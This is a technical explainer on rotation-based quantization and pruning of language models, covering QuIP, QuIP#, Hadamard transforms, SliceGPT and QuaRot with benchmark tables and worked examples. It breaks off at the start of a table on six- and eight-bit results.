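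A random rotation makes incoherence very likely, whatever the original matrices. Chee and colleagues proved that, with high probability, μ is no larger than a power of the logarithm of the matrix size. From this they derived a bound on the proxy loss that depends only on the number of bits, the Frobenius norm of W and the eigenvalues of H. The size and position of individual outliers no longer matter, and each extra bit divides the bound by four.

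The full guarantee, which also ensures that no weight falls outside the grid, requires a slower version of the algorithm. Chee and colleagues didn't use that version in practice because weights rarely fell outside the grid. The guarantee applies to each layer separately and doesn't limit the error of the whole model.

### Undoing the rotations at run time

The model stores the rounded version of W̃. To use it, the model rotates the input by V, multiplies by the stored matrix, and rotates the result back by Uᵀ. Without rounding, this would give exactly the original output:

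Uᵀ(W̃(Vx)) = UᵀU W VᵀV x = Wx

This identity holds for any matrix multiplication, regardless of the residual stream's symmetry, the type of norm or what comes before or after the layer. For example, the OPT models in QuIP's experiments use LayerNorm and needed no conversion to RMSNorm. Norms on a block's output, which break the symmetry in Gemma 4, would not interfere either. Each matrix can have its own U and V, whereas rotating the residual stream requires one rotation for the whole model. But the stream keeps its original coordinates and its outliers.

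The rotations add computation for every token. A full random rotation of 4,096 entries takes about 16.8 million multiplications, as many as multiplying by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. QuIP therefore builds each rotation from two small ones as a Kronecker product. It arranges the 4,096 entries in a 64 × 64 square, multiplies the square by one random 64 × 64 rotation on the left and another on the right, and reads the entries back out. This takes 524,288 multiplications. The rotations take up almost no storage because they can be regenerated from a random seed. QuaRot later avoided much of the extra computation by fusing rotations into neighboring weights.

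Even so, QuIP took 81 milliseconds per token on OPT-66B, compared with 53 for GPTQ. Its rotations ran in ordinary PyTorch code, while the GPTQ implementation used an optimized routine for matrix multiplication.

### QuIP's results

At 2 bits per weight, GPTQ raised the perplexity of Llama 2 70B on WikiText-2, a test set of Wikipedia articles, from 3.32 to 123.9. QuIP raised it to 6.33. That was still a large loss of quality, but the model remained usable. Chee and colleagues also tested each rounding method with and without their processing on OPT-30B, whose perplexity at 16 bits is 9.56:

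| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round-to-nearest | 10.77 | 1,565 | 41,548 |
| Round-to-nearest with incoherence processing | 9.77 | 9.89 | 12.04 |
| GPTQ | 9.59 | 10.32 | 71.70 |
| GPTQ with incoherence processing (QuIP) | 9.60 | 9.79 | 11.48 |

At 2 bits, the processing mattered much more than the choice of rounding method. At 4 bits, it made no difference to GPTQ.

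Rotation accounts for only part of the gain. The processing also rescales the columns of W and sets the range of the grid from the Frobenius norm instead of the largest weight. In a 3-bit test on OPT-350M, perplexity averaged over three datasets was 42.28 with rotation alone, 32.62 with rescaling alone, 31.32 with both, and 26.36 when the range was changed as well.

### Hadamard matrices

*QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) replaced the Kronecker-product rotations with Hadamard matrices, which are square matrices with perpendicular rows and entries that are all 1 or −1. Dividing a d × d Hadamard matrix by √d makes it orthogonal.

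The standard construction starts with the 1 × 1 matrix (1) and doubles the size repeatedly. Each step places four copies of the current matrix in a square and flips all the signs in the bottom-right copy. Two steps give the 4 × 4 matrix with rows

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1)

Multiplying (8, 0, 0, 0) by this matrix gives (8, 8, 8, 8), and dividing by √4 gives (4, 4, 4, 4). The vector's length is still 8, but its largest entry is half as large. With 4,096 coordinates, a single entry of 8 would become 4,096 entries of 0.125.

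The recursive structure also makes the multiplication fast. Instead of using the whole matrix, one replaces pairs of entries (a, b) with (a + b, a − b), first for neighboring entries, then for entries two apart, then four apart, and so on. For (7, 1, −1, 1), the steps are:

1. Neighboring entries: (7 + 1, 7 − 1, −1 + 1, −1 − 1) = (8, 6, 0, −2)
2. Entries two apart: (8 + 0, 6 − 2, 8 − 0, 6 + 2) = (8, 4, 8, 8)
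3. Division by √4: (4, 2, 4, 4)

Each round takes d additions or subtractions, and there are log₂ d rounds. For 4,096 entries, that makes 12 rounds and 49,152 additions or subtractions. Only the final scaling uses multiplication.

A fixed Hadamard matrix doesn't flatten every vector. For example, it turns (4, 4, 4, 4) back into (8, 0, 0, 0). Flipping each entry's sign with probability 1/2 before the transform makes this unlikely for long vectors. If only the last sign flips, the vector becomes (4, 4, 4, −4), which the transform leaves unchanged. With four equal entries, half of all sign patterns still leave only one nonzero entry after the transform, but with 4,096 equal entries the chance is 8,192 in 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

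Each output entry is the sum of all the input entries with random signs, divided by √d. Large positive and negative terms mostly offset each other, so very large sums are rare. Jokar shows that the expected crest factor is at most √(2 ln 2d) for any input vector. With 4,096 entries, the bound is about 4.2, while a vector with a single nonzero entry has a crest factor of 64 before rotation. In a real activation matrix, Jokar measured the crest factor drop from 28 to 5.

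### What QuIP# changed

Tseng and colleagues switched to randomized Hadamard transforms for three reasons. The transforms take on the order of n log n steps instead of n√n, need almost no multiplications, and give a better bound on μ for the weights, which grows with the logarithm of the matrix size instead of the square of that logarithm. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, μ is below about 45 with 99% probability, compared with a possible maximum of 4,096.

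The doubling construction only produces sizes that are powers of two. For other sizes, QuIP# combines a Hadamard matrix whose size is a power of two with a known Hadamard matrix of another size. For example, the feed-forward blocks of Llama 2 70B have a width of 28,672, which is 1,024 × 28. Where no suitable matrix is known, QuIP# can use a randomized Fourier transform, which did almost as well in tests. *Pairwise-Independent Dithering for Single-Stage Hadamard Quantization* (2026) instead pads the vector with zeros up to the next power of two, but this can nearly double the number of entries to store.

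QuIP# also changed the grid. After the transform, the weights roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, so groups of eight weights form a ball-shaped cloud in eight dimensions. Rounding each weight separately to four levels gives 4⁸ = 65,536 possible groups, but these fill a cube, and many lie in its corners, where all eight weights are large and few real groups fall.

QuIP# instead rounds eight weights at a time to the nearest of 65,536 points. These points lie within a ball and come from a shifted copy of the E8 lattice, a regular arrangement that packs equal balls as densely as possible in eight dimensions. Because the lattice is highly symmetric, QuIP# can represent all the points with a table of only 256 patterns, which fits in a GPU's fastest memory. Each group of eight weights takes 16 bits, of which 8 select a pattern, 7 give signs (the eighth sign follows from the others), and 1 selects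 a small shift. The same table works for every weight matrix because the rotation gives them all roughly the same distribution.

Finally, QuIP# fine-tunes the parts of the model it hasn't yet rounded to compensate for errors in the parts it has. The 2-bit results for Llama 2 show the effect of each change on WikiText-2 perplexity:

| Version | 7B | 13B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, 16 bits | 5.12 | 4.57 | 3.12 |
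| QuIP | not reported | 13.5 | 5.90 |
| QuIP# with Hadamard transforms only | 11.2 | 7.04 | 4.58 |
| With the E8 codebook added | 8.22 | 6.06 | 4.16 |
| With fine-tuning added | 6.19 | 5.35 | 3.91 |

These tests used longer passages than those in the QuIP paper, which lowers perplexity. Tseng and colleagues attribute the improvement from the second row to the third to the Hadamard transform, but they took the QuIP numbers from another paper, so differences in setup may explain part of it. QuIP# was also about twice as fast as QuIP on the same type of GPU.

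### Later 2-bit methods

Newer methods improve on these results while keeping the Hadamard transform. *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced the E8 codebook with trellis codes, which round 256 weights together. The bits for neighboring weights overlap, so the model can decode long sequences without an enormous table. When Gaussian numbers with variance 1 are rounded to 2 bits, the mean squared error is 0.118 for the best method that treats each number separately, 0.089 for QuIP#'s codebook and about 0.069 for QTIP, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.063. QTIP lowered the 2-bit perplexity of Llama 2 7B from QuIP#'s 6.19 to 5.86, at about the same speed.

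*Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (Tseng, Sun and De Sa, 2025) also changes the proxy loss, arguing that the earlier one is a poor proxy because it ignores how later layers transform an error. Its method, YAQA, adds a second matrix that estimates how much errors in each output of a layer affect the model's final predictions. With QTIP's 2-bit codes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, perplexity was 9.39 with GPTQ's rounding and 8.39 with YAQA's, compared with 6.50 for the original model.

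YAQA originally took an estimated 8.6 days to round a 70-billion-parameter model on one GPU. In *GPTQ-2D*, Chen, Hoefler and Alistarh (2026) reduced this to 1.6 hours with an algorithm that computes the same rounding. They used Hadamard transforms at 2 bits but not at 4 bits, where they gave each group of 32 weights its own step size. Their 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 6.66 without rotation.

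### Worst-case inputs

A randomized Hadamard transform is a poor substitute for a truly random rotation on some inputs. *Quantizing With Randomized Hadamard Transforms* (Ben-Basat, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vector with two equal entries and zeros elsewhere. Whatever the random signs, the two entries cancel in half of the output coordinates and add up in the other half. The output therefore contains only zero and two values of opposite sign, while a random rotation would produce a nearly Gaussian spread.

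This does little harm when the largest entry sets the step size, because Jokar's bound on the crest factor still holds. It matters more for methods that choose their quantization levels to fit a Gaussian distribution.

Ben-Basat and colleagues proved that applying two transforms in a row, each with new random signs, solves the problem for methods that round each coordinate separately. For every input, the probability that a given coordinate (scaled to variance 1) falls below any threshold differs from the Gaussian probability by at most 1.28/√d, which is 0.02 for d = 4,096 coordinates.

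In the proof, the first transform spreads out the vector's entries, so that the sum of their cubed absolute values is at most about 2.28/√d on average for a vector of length 1. The second transform turns each coordinate into a sum of these small entries with random signs. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, a version of the central limit theorem with explicit error bounds, the distribution of such a sum differs from a Gaussian by at most 0.5606 times the sum of the cubes.

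Codebooks that round several coordinates together also need those coordinates to be nearly independent. After two transforms, some inputs still produce pairs of coordinates that are always equal or opposite. Ben-Basat and colleagues proved that a third transform makes these correlations shrink as d grows, so any fixed codebook has nearly the same average error as it would on Gaussian data. QuIP# applies only one transform along each side of a weight matrix, so these guarantees don't cover its codebook, as Jokar notes.

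In practice the difference seems to be small. Ben-Basat and colleagues tested a 3-bit codebook on vectors with only 32 nonzero entries, and three transforms reduced the error by 7% to 9% compared with one. They also devised a quick test of whether a vector is already flat enough to skip a transform. On weights, activations, cache entries and gradients from a small Qwen model, the test let them skip the second transform for 81.7% of the vectors when rounding coordinates separately, and the third for 30.3% when using a codebook. Changing the rounding method can also remove the need for extra transforms. *DASHQuant* (2026) does this and proves an error bound that holds for every input after a single transform.

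## SliceGPT: rotating in order to delete coordinates

QuIP and its successors store every weight in fewer bits. SliceGPT, published in 2024, instead removes weights, which is known as pruning, and keeps the rest at their original precision. Most pruning methods set individual weights to zero, which leaves the matrices the same size, so the model runs faster only if the hardware and software can skip the zeros. SliceGPT deletes whole coordinates of the residual stream, so every matrix that reads from the stream loses rows and every matrix that writes to it loses columns. The smaller matrices are otherwise ordinary, so the model runs faster without special software.

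When Ashkboos and colleagues removed the rows or columns of weights with the smallest norm (their length as vectors) without rotating first, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose into the thousands after just a few deletions. This is surprising because Dettmers and colleagues had found that zeroing seven random coordinates barely affected perplexity. One possible explanation is that some of the small weights belonged to important outlier coordinates, whose values are so large that the weights multiplying them can be small. SliceGPT also ranks coordinates by their activations instead of their weights, so the baseline's failure can't be attributed to the lack of rotation alone.

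### From calibration text to smaller matrices

SliceGPT rotates the stream so that some coordinates carry very little, and then deletes those. After converting any LayerNorm to RMSNorm, it works through the model block by block:

1. Run calibration text through the model and record the normalized stream vector x of every token at this block. The main experiments used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens.
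2. Add up the matrices xᵀx over all tokens. The sum, C, is the signal's second-moment matrix, with d rows and d columns.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of C, sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and make them the columns of a rotation Q.
4. Rotate the stream by Q and change the adjacent weights to match.
5. Keep the first coordinates and delete the rest, along with the matching rows of W_in and columns of W_out and W_embd.
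6. Go on to the next block, using signals from the partly sliced model.

Steps 2 and 3 are principal component analysis (PCA) without subtracting the mean. After the rotation, each coordinate's eigenvalue equals the sum of its squared values over all tokens. Deleting the coordinates with the smallest eigenvalues therefore removes less of the signal's squared length than deleting any other set of equally many directions. QuIP does the opposite, spreading the eigenvectors of a similar matrix, H, over all the coordinates.

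The eigenvectors have to be accurate. In a test on Llama 2 70B with 128 calibration passages and 25% of the coordinates deleted, computing the eigenvectors in single instead of double precision raised perplexity from 4.89 to 7.01.

### The exact step and the lossy step

Rotation is exact, so all the error comes from deletion. Suppose the calibration text consists of two tokens whose normalized vectors are (1, 1) and (1.24, 0.68), and the next matrix has a single column with weights 1 and 2. Then C has rows (2.54, 1.84) and (1.84, 1.46). Its eigenvectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalues 3.92 and 0.08. The rotated weights are 0.8 · 1 + 0.6 · 2 = 2 and −0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · 2 = 1.

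| | First token | Second token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original vector | (1, 1) | (1.24, 0.68) |
| Output with weights (1, 2) | 3 | 2.6 |
| Rotated vector | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| Output with rotated weights (2, 1) | 3 | 2.6 |
| Output after deleting the second rotated coordinate | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Output after deleting the second original coordinate | 1 | 1.24 |

Deleting the second rotated coordinate removes 2% of the signal's squared length and changes each output by 0.2. Deleting the second original coordinate removes 37% and changes the outputs by 2 and 1.36. But even the better deletion makes the two tokens indistinguishable, because the whole difference between them lay in the deleted direction. (In a real model the deletion takes place before the norm, which then slightly enlarges what is left.)

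### A different rotation for each block

Ashkboos and colleagues originally planned to use one rotation for the whole model, which would have added no overhead at run time. They found that the signals at different blocks were not aligned. A direction that carries little of the signal at one block can carry a lot of it at another, so a shared rotation would have let them delete only directions that carry little at every block.

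SliceGPT therefore gives each block its own rotation. If two successive blocks use Q₁ and Q₂, an extra matrix on the residual path, Q₁ᵀQ₂, converts the stream from one to the other:

xQ₁ · Q₁ᵀQ₂ = xQ₂

The residual path has no weights that can absorb this matrix. SliceGPT deletes rows and columns from the matrix too, but the smaller matrix still takes up memory and adds a multiplication to every block.

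Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. When slicing reduces its 4,096 coordinates to 3,072, each added matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Together, the matrices have about 600 million entries, equal to 9% of the original model's parameter count. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) reports that deleting 25% of the coordinates made this model only 15.3% smaller.

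### Perplexity

Ashkboos and colleagues compared SliceGPT with SparseGPT, a pruning method that can set two of every four neighboring weights to zero, a pattern that some GPUs can exploit. These are the perplexities on WikiText-2:

| Model | Original | 25% sliced | 30% sliced | SparseGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 7.24 | 8.12 | 8.69 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.88 | 6.30 | 6.99 | 7.07 |
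| Llama 2 70B | 3.32 | 4.60 | 5.05 | 4.98 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.85 | 11.90 | 12.51 | 13.00 |
| OPT 66B | 9.33 | 9.68 | 9.85 | 10.22 |

Larger models lose less performance, and OPT loses less than Llama 2. The comparison with SparseGPT favors SliceGPT, because SparseGPT removes half of the weights and SliceGPT removes fewer. When SliceGPT deleted half of the coordinates of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose to 17.17.

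SliceGPT's results depend heavily on the calibration text. These models scored better on WikiText-2 because their calibration passages came from its training portion. When Thrash and colleagues instead calibrated SliceGPT with the same amount of text from educational web pages and deleted 20% of the coordinates of Llama 2 7B, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 14.68, compared with 6.64 in the original experiments.

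Some newer models also tolerate slicing less well. In *IrekoGPT*, Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) applied SliceGPT to several models at 25% slicing, calibrating on WikiText-2. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 7.50 for Llama 2 7B, but from 6.24 to 13.73 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Task accuracy and speed

For tests of task accuracy, Ashkboos and colleagues also calibrated on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, and then briefly fine-tuned some of the sliced models on about 5,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives average accuracy on five tasks that test common sense and science knowledge, with 25% of coordinates deleted:

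| Model | Original | Sliced with WikiText-2 | Sliced with Alpaca | Sliced and fine-tuned with Alpaca |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.0% | 55.5% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.6% | 69.8% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| OPT 66B | 66.2% | 65.2% | 65.3% | no improvement found |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 72.2% | 54.5% | 62.5% | 65.2% |

Fine-tuning with Alpaca brought Llama 2 70B's accuracy within one percentage point of the original model's. Fine-tuning with WikiText-2 helped much less, leaving accuracy at 71.3%. Ashkboos and colleagues attribute the difference to Alpaca's similarity to the test tasks, so some of the recovered accuracy may not carry over to other uses.

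Llama 2 70B took 125 milliseconds to generate a token on four A100 GPUs before slicing and 110 milliseconds on three afterward. The time per token fell by only 12%, but total GPU time fell by 34%, mainly because the sliced model fits on fewer GPUs. Ashkboos and colleagues acknowledge that better serving software could speed up the original model more than the sliced one. When two H100 GPUs processed many requests at once, slicing made the 70B model 1.55 times as fast, partly because the freed memory allowed batches twice as large. The 13B model, which already had spare memory on one GPU, became only 6% faster.

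### Why OPT slices better than Llama 2

Ashkboos and colleagues looked for an explanation in the eigenvalues. If a few are much larger than the rest, a few directions carry most of the signal and SliceGPT can delete the others. They compared the inputs to the feed-forward blocks of OPT 6.7B and Llama 2 7B and found that Llama 2's eigenvalues were closer together, with no clearly dominant directions.

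In both models the eigenvalues fell off faster in early layers than in later ones (except in the first layer of Llama 2), which suggested that more coordinates could be deleted early on. SliceGPT therefore tested discarding the same share of the signal at every block instead of the same number of coordinates, aiming to delete about 25% overall. This improved the perplexity of OPT 66B from 9.75 to 9.63, although it also deleted slightly less, 24.1%. The perplexity of Llama 2 7B worsened from 6.84 to 7.63, even though the deletion was also only 24.1%. In Llama 2, the size of the discarded signal is therefore a poor guide to how much can be deleted from a block.

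### Taking the model's output into account

Thrash and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that this is SliceGPT's main flaw. PCA measures how much of the signal lies in a direction, but not how strongly the model's output depends on that direction. They measure the damage by the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another, here the token predictions before and after a change. For a small change δ to one token's stream, it is approximately

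½ δSδᵀ

where the matrix S describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. They estimate S from gradients, averaging over tokens and ignoring interactions between tokens and between layers.

For a single direction u, written as a column of length 1, SliceGPT looks for the smallest uᵀCu. Thrash and colleagues look for the smallest product

(uᵀCu)(uᵀSu)

Suppose one direction has a signal of 1 and a sensitivity of 10, and another has a signal of 4 and a sensitivity of 1. SliceGPT would delete the first because its signal is smaller. The new method multiplies signal by sensitivity, which gives 10 and 4, so it would delete the second. If the output were equally sensitive to every direction, the two methods would agree.

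Finding the best set of many directions is harder. Thrash and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of τC + S/τ with the smallest eigenvalues, where τ is a positive number that balances signal against sensitivity. These eigenvectors minimize an upper bound on the damage. Thrash and colleagues repeat the calculation for five values of τ and keep the set with the lowest estimated damage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure took 74 minutes, compared with 63 for SliceGPT.

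With 30% of the coordinates of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct deleted, the new method lowered perplexity from SliceGPT's 57.17 to 30.14 and raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 47.4% to 49.4%. The sliced model was still much worse than the original, which had a perplexity of 11.76 and an average accuracy of 60.6%. At the same level of slicing, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 55.1% on grade-school math problems with the new method and 52.8% with SliceGPT, compared with 85.3% for the original model.

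The size of the improvement again depends on the calibration text. When Thrash and colleagues switched to RedPajama, another large text collection, SliceGPT's perplexity on the 3B model fell from 57.17 to 36.77, while the new method's barely changed, at 29.58. Accounting for sensitivity seems to make the choice of directions depend less on the calibration text, at least in this model.

### Slicing inside the blocks instead

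Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IntraSlice*, object to slicing the residual stream at all, because errors from successive deletions accumulate in the stream and the extra matrices on the residual path slow the model down. They keep the stream at full width and compress the vectors inside the blocks, such as each attention head's values, where neighboring weights can absorb the change of coordinates.

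At 30% pruning, they measured a perplexity of 7.11 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 8.64 for SliceGPT. For Llama 3 8B, the perplexities were 10.25 and 17.02. PCA accounts for only part of the gain, since a simpler version of their method that doesn't rotate anything still reached 7.74 on Llama 2 7B. That version removes whole heads and hidden units, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, and prunes some layers more than others.

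### Storing a sliced model in less space

He and colleagues kept SliceGPT's method but found a more compact way to store the result. An ordinary transformer allows one free rotation of the residual stream. In a sliced model, the extra matrices allow a separate one after every block, since the matrix on the next stretch of the residual path can undo it. SliceGPT saves one of these many equivalent versions of the model. The choice of version makes no difference to the output, so one can use it to store other data. This technique is known as bits-back coding:

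1. Before saving, rotate each block's output matrix W_out to a standard position, in which W_outᵀW_out is diagonal.
2. When saving W_out, remove some bits from the end of the file written so far, interpret them as a rotation R, and save W_outR instead.
3. When loading, compute the eigenvectors of (W_outR)ᵀ(W_outR), which reveal R. Undo the rotation, and convert R back into the bits removed in step 2.

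The eigenvectors don't determine the signs of R's rows, so the file stores one extra bit per row. For Llama 2 7B with 25% of its coordinates deleted, each R holds 3,072 · 3,071/2, or about 4.7 million, numbers. The saving is therefore about half the space that the extra matrices take up.

The stored model was 19.5% smaller than the original, up from 15.3% with SliceGPT alone. Perplexity rose from 7.56 to 7.59 because recovering R from 16-bit weights introduces small errors. The file includes corrections for the largest ones. Across the OPT and Llama 2 models, the method saved 3% to 5%. He and colleagues had estimated about 10% in theory, but their formula leaves out the embedding and head. It also treats every weight matrix as d × d, although those in feed-forward blocks are several times larger. The method reduces only storage and download size, since one has to decode the weights before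 running the model.

### Choosing the width at run time

SliceGPT fixes the number of coordinates in advance, so a device whose free memory varies would need several versions of the model. Moriello and colleagues instead keep all the eigenvectors, ordered by importance, so the device can use as many coordinates as it has room for.

Simply cutting such a model to 75% of its width gave Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 8.62, compared with 7.50 for a version sliced for that width. The full-width signals used to choose each rotation differ from those in the narrower model. Moriello and colleagues reduced the perplexity to 7.92 by collecting calibration signals at several widths and adjusting the value matrices to compensate for the missing coordinates.

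### Skipping different coordinates for each token

Slicing deletes the same coordinates for every token. Activation sparsity instead sets the least important entries of each token's vector to zero and skips the weights that would have multiplied them. Those weights stay in memory because another token may need them.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WINA*, rank each entry by its absolute value times the length of the row of weights that it multiplies. If Wⱼ is row j of the matrix, setting a group of entries to zero changes the output by the sum of xⱼWⱼ over that group. The squared length of this change is

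Σⱼ xⱼ²|Wⱼ|² + Σⱼ≠ₖ xⱼxₖ(Wⱼ · Wₖ)

The ranking includes only the first sum. The second sum is zero if the rows are perpendicular, and WINA uses a SliceGPT-style rotation to make them perpendicular. Any matrix W can be factored as AΣBᵀ, where A and B have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal. Choosing Q = A gives QᵀW = ΣBᵀ, whose rows are perpendicular. In random networks with this property, zeroing half the entries of a layer's input caused an average error of 2.70 with WINA's ranking and 4.86 with ranking by absolute value alone.

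In a real transformer, a rotation that adds no computation at run time has to be the same throughout the model. It can make the rows of one matrix exactly perpendicular, but it generally can't do so for all the others. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) fits rotations to the weights in another way, by looking for coordinates in which structured matrices with fewer parameters can approximate the weights.

Agarwalla and Lin (2026), in *TopK-Guided*, adopt WINA's rotation and don't criticize SliceGPT, but they object to WINA using the same sparsity target for every token and block. They let the share of zeroed entries vary from token to token by up to one percentage point in either direction, and they zero fewer entries in blocks whose output is more sensitive.

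With 70% of entries set to zero, this lowered the perplexity of Llama 3 8B on web text from WINA's 27.78 to 21.55 and raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 55.3% to 57.9%. For Llama 2 7B, perplexity fell from 10.72 to 10.15. With 30% set to zero, it fell by only 0.01 in both models. Agarwalla and Lin tested their two changes separately but did not test the rotation separately. TEAL, an earlier method without rotation, had a lower perplexity than WINA on Llama 3 8B at 70% (24.09) but also a lower accuracy (52.6%). Agarwalla and Lin counted the operations saved but did not measure how much faster the model ran.

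## QuaRot: random Hadamard rotations for 4-bit weights, activations and cache

QuaRot, which Ashkboos and colleagues published shortly after SliceGPT, rotates the residual stream as SliceGPT does, but its goal, like QuIP's, is to make numbers easier to round. Unlike QuIP, it keeps the stream rotated from the embedding to the final norm, which also removes the outliers from the activations.

That rotation cancels inside the blocks, so QuaRot adds more rotations there. Some are fused into the weights, and the model computes the others online, at run time.

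### One token's path through a layer

In Llama 2 7B, the stream has 4,096 coordinates. Each attention block has 32 heads with 128 entries each, and the hidden vector of each feed-forward block has 11,008 entries. QuaRot first folds the norms' gains into the weights and rotates the stream by a randomized Hadamard matrix Q. A token then passes through a layer in these steps:

1. The stream arrives as xQ. The model normalizes it and rounds the result to 4 bits, with one step size for the whole token.
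2. The model multiplies this vector by the query, key and value matrices, which contain Qᵀ. Apart from rounding errors, the queries and keys are the same as in the original model. The value matrix also contains a 128-entry Hadamard rotation for each head, so the values come out rotated.
3. The model applies the position encoding to the queries and keys, and then a 128-entry Hadamard transform to each head's query and key.
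4. It rounds the new keys and values to 4 bits and stores them in the cache.
5. Each head compares its query with the cached keys and averages the cached values. The rotations of queries and keys cancel in the comparison, but the averaged values are still rotated.
6. Another transform mixes the 32 heads. The model rounds the result to 4 bits and multiplies it by W_out, which undoes the rotations of the values and applies Q. It adds the product to the stream.
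7. The feed-forward block normalizes and rounds the stream again. W_gate and W_up cancel Q, and the nonlinearity works in the original coordinates.
8. A Hadamard transform rotates the 11,008 hidden entries. The model rounds them and multiplies them by W_down, which undoes this transform and applies Q. It adds the product to the stream.

In QuaRot, only the multiplications by weight matrices use 4-bit integer arithmetic. The model converts cached keys and values back to 16 bits before using them, and it never rounds the queries or the residual stream. Ashkboos and colleagues leave rounding the residual stream to future work.

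### Fused and online rotations

The table shows where each rotation happens. The last column gives the names that Liu and colleagues introduced in SpinQuant and that much of the software now uses.

| Rotated vector | Rotation applied by | Rotation undone by | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream | Embedding, W_out and W_down | Every matrix that reads the stream | R1 |
| Values, within each head | W_v | W_out | R2 |
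| Attention output, across heads | Online transform | W_out | none |
| Queries and keys | Online transforms | Each other | R3 |
| Feed-forward hidden vector | Online transform | W_down | R4 |

The rotation of the values is half of a larger one. Suppose there are two heads with two entries each, and their outputs are (8, 0) and (0, 0). Rotating within each head gives (5.66, 5.66) and (0, 0). Combining matching entries of the two heads then gives (4, 4) and (4, 4), which is what a four-entry Hadamard transform of (8, 0, 0, 0) would give. For Llama 2 7B, the same identity is

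H₄₀₉₆ = (I ⊗ H₁₂₈)(H₃₂ ⊗ I)

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product and Hₙ is a Hadamard rotation of n entries. I ⊗ H₁₂₈ works within heads and H₃₂ ⊗ I works across them. Fusing the rotation within heads saves 7 of the 12 rounds of a fast 4,096-entry transform. The other 5 have to run online because each head averages its values with its own attention weights. They are worth having, since rotating within heads divides a lone outlier by about 11, while the full transform divides it by 64.

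Queries and keys need online transforms because of the position encoding. For each generated token, QuaRot only has to transform the new query and key. It never rounds the queries, and rotates them only to cancel the rotation of the keys. Caching the keys before the position encoding would remove the need to rotate the queries, but the model would then have to undo the rotation and apply the position encoding to every cached key each time it generates a token.

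In the feed-forward block, QuaRot can fuse only the inverse rotation, because of the nonlinearity.

Q has random signs, but the rotations inside the blocks use plain Hadamard matrices, without the protection that random signs give.

### One and a half transforms or four

Ashkboos and colleagues count one and a half online transforms per layer, one in the feed-forward block and half of one across the attention heads. This count excludes the transforms of queries and keys. QuIP# uses two transforms per weight matrix, or 14 in a Llama layer, which has seven weight matrices.

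Liu and colleagues count four online transforms per block in QuaRot and two in SpinQuant, but don't list them. Neither way of counting the query and key transforms gives both numbers, since counting them separately gives four for QuaRot and three for SpinQuant, while counting them as one gives three and two. Either way, SpinQuant uses one fewer transform per block because it omits the one across heads.

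### Accuracy at 4 bits

Ashkboos and colleagues rounded the weights with GPTQ, using 128 passages from WikiText-2's training portion, and rounded activations to the nearest level. Rotating Llama 2 70B took 5 minutes on one A100 GPU, and GPTQ took another two hours. These are the perplexities on WikiText-2 with 4-bit weights, activations and cache:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
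| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, 16 bits | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant | 83.12 | 35.88 | not reported |
| OmniQuant | 14.26 | 12.30 | not reported |
| QUIK | 8.87 | 7.78 | 6.91 |
| QuaRot | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

The comparison with SmoothQuant and OmniQuant isn't quite even, because both used round-to-nearest for the weights while QuaRot used GPTQ. But QuaRot with round-to-nearest still reached 8.37 on the 7B model, so GPTQ explains only part of its lead. QUIK also used GPTQ, and it kept 256 outlier coordinates at higher precision.

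A method called Atom came much closer. It keeps 128 outlier coordinates at higher precision and gives every group of 128 numbers its own step size. With the same group size, QuaRot had a perplexity of 5.93 on the 7B model, compared with Atom's 6.03, and the two tied at 5.26 on the 13B model. Rotation's main advantage over Atom is that no coordinates need to be kept at higher precision.

Since GPTQ saw text from WikiText-2, accuracy on other tasks is a useful check. Ashkboos and colleagues averaged it over six tasks that test common sense, science knowledge and word prediction:

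| Model | 16 bits | QuaRot, W4A4KV4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.82% | 65.64% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.59% | 69.79% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.07% | 75.98% |

The 7B model lost between 2.3 points, on questions about everyday physics, and 5.4 points, on the harder of two sets of science questions.

Most of the remaining damage comes from the activations. When Ashkboos and colleagues rounded only one part of the 7B model to 4 bits, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.51 for the cache, 5.60 for the weights and 5.94 for the activations. These increases add up to 0.64, close to the 0.63 increase when all three are rounded, although the settings differed slightly between tests. Rotation makes activations much easier to round, but they remain harder to round than weights.

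Rotation lowered GPTQ's perplexity on Llama 2 70B from 25.30 to 5.60 at 2 bits per weight, with activations and cache left at 16 bits. The 7B model's perplexity was still 22.07 with rotation. QuaRot rotates four of the seven matrices in each layer on the input side only, whereas QuIP rotates every matrix on both sides.

### Six and eight bits, and newer models

With more bits, QuaRot needs neither GPTQ nor any calibration text. The table gives perplexity when weights, activations and cache all have the same number of bits:

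| Bits | 7B, round-to-nearest | 7B, GPTQ | 70B, round-to-nearest | 70B, GPTQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
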